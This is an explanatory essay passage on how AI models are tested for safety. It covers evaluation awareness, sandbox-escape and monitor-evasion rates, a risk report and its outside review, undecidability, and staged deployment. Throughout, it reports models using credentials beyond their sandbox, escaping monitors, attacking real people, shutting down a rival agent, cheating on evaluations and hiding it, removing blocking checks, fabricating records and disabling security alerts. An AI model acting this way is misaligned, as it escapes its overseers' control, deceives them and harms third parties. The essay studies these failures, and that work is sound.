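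However, Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. This may be because of what the models thought the test was for. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings respected them 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. The latter presumably took the warning itself for a trick. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. The sample was small and the test cases only roughly matched the real ones, but the result is hard to reconcile with the simple view that models behave better when they are being tested.

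Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosure meant to limit what a model can reach). The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The fall could therefore reflect better training, more suspicion, or both.

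cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the company for not separating these explanations. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal workings during audits and found that in 43% of transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Developers could find out by running the same task with and without the clues that give a test away.

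A model can also mistake real life for a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

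Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says it believes the scenario is not real. A traffic agent that would close every road in what it believed was a simulation might also do so in a real city if it mistook the city for a simulation.

Much of this evidence comes from reading what models write as they reason, and that is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

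In the most weakly protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor in this experiment had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning. According to 凤凰网, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

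### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Developers have to combine evidence like this to judge whether a model is safe to use. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Its reasons included behaviour in controlled tests, such as one in which several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

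Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that these models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, partly because of experience with earlier models. That argument depends on how well evidence from earlier models applies to new ones. The report acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness could be more common than Anthropic believes.

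Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

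The review was fairly brief, and METR based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

An argument that an AI is safe because its capabilities are limited can be sound, but it must be reassessed whenever those capabilities grow. A city that trusts its planning agent because the agent couldn't organise a road shutdown would have to reconsider when it installed a better model, even if the old one had never done anything wrong. If the city instead had good evidence that the agent's training had made it trustworthy, that evidence might also apply to the better model. METR did not find evidence of that quality in the report.

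### What nobody can prove about every program

Mathematical proof could in principle cover situations that nobody has tested. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, discusses a 2021 argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that no general procedure can guarantee control over intelligent machines, because such a procedure would also solve the *halting problem*, the provably unsolvable problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually finish or run for ever.

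Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a program will ever close the city's roads. If we add an instruction at the end of any calculation to close every road, the new program will close the roads if and only if the calculation finishes. The checker could therefore be used to find out whether any calculation finishes.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will finish. Suppose one could. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses the first to check whether that program would finish if given its own text. If it would, D runs for ever, and if it wouldn't, D stops. Given its own text, D would finish if and only if it didn't finish, which is a contradiction.

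Under Rice's theorem, a more general result, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the outputs it produces from its inputs have a given property, unless all programs or no programs have that property. Fox argues that the theorem does not automatically extend to the traits people want in machines, such as being contained or moral, so deciding whether an arbitrary machine has such a trait is not necessarily impossible. Even if a trait is not provably undecidable, though, there may be no known way to check for it.

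The more practical reply is that developers don't need to check *every* program. Fox accepts that proof may well be possible for particular systems and requirements, such as people being able to turn a system off. A checker may also return "can't tell". Programmers use such checkers every day. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the computer, may reject some programs that would have run without trouble, because it can't confirm in advance that they are sound. Developers can likewise refuse to use any system whose safety they can't prove, and design systems with the proof in mind.

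A short proof can show that a system will never set a speed limit outside a chosen range, even if nobody understands the neural network that proposes the limits. Suppose the last step in the software raises any limit below 30 km/h to 30 and lowers any limit above 50 to 50. As long as that step works and nothing can bypass it, no limit outside that range can reach the streets. Mobileye's rule for keeping a safe distance works similarly, by restricting whatever the rest of the driving software decides.

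These proofs cover only what the developers wrote down. It is easy to state precisely that every speed limit must be between 30 and 50, but hard to do the same for "no resident is worse off in a way they would object to". The method is also harder to apply to an agent that writes and runs its own code, because the checker has to handle whatever programs the agent produces. The checker can reject every program it can't prove harmless, but if the agent's job is to write complicated software, that may mean rejecting most of its work.

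### What testing does well

Pinker's confidence in testing is reasonable for failures that happen often. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI put each of five leading models through 475 runs of cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. The models looked up answers online, got round network restrictions and probed the evaluation software. In one test that was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly, a model ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach AISI's own systems. In 475 runs, testers have a 99% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one run out of 100, but only a 5% chance of seeing one that occurs in one run out of 10,000.

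The more capable models were not more likely to cheat, which AISI takes as a sign that training matters more than capability. When asked, the models both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, so people learned about the cheating mostly by watching them. Models that cheat this openly are not carrying out a careful treacherous turn, at least not on these tasks. Developers can find the behaviour, try to train it away, and run the same tests again.

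Developers can search for rarer failures instead of waiting for them to occur. OpenAI gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to look for ways to make a model misbehave, and lets them change the task after seeing how the model responds. According to OpenAI, the auditors have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and fabricated records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Fabricating records would be a serious fault in a system with access to a city's accident database.

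The 3/*p* rule doesn't apply to such a search, because the auditors choose the situations instead of sampling them from real use. Developers therefore can't use the results to estimate how often a failure will happen. If the auditors find one, developers learn that it can happen, and otherwise they learn something about how hard it is to provoke.

Monitoring real use reveals situations that no tester invented. OpenAI has disclosed that a user told one of its agents not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover those too. This is a mild version of the literalism in the traffic example, and it arose from an everyday work instruction.

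Testing also lets developers release a system in stages and limit the harm at each one. If a system has completed *n* trips without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. A next stage with twice as many trips should then have no more than about six failures, and one with ten times as many should have no more than about 30. The size of the next stage should depend on how bad a failure could be, since a city might accept the risk of six minor collisions but not of six deaths.

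By the same arithmetic, no next step is acceptable when a single failure would be a catastrophe. The arithmetic also holds only if the next stage resembles the last. Suppose the city gives its traffic system control of one more district every three months. Each expansion is a fair test of how the system handles a district much like the others, but the final one also gives it control of every road at once, which has never been tested. The city could avoid that untested step by keeping the main ambulance routes under separate control.
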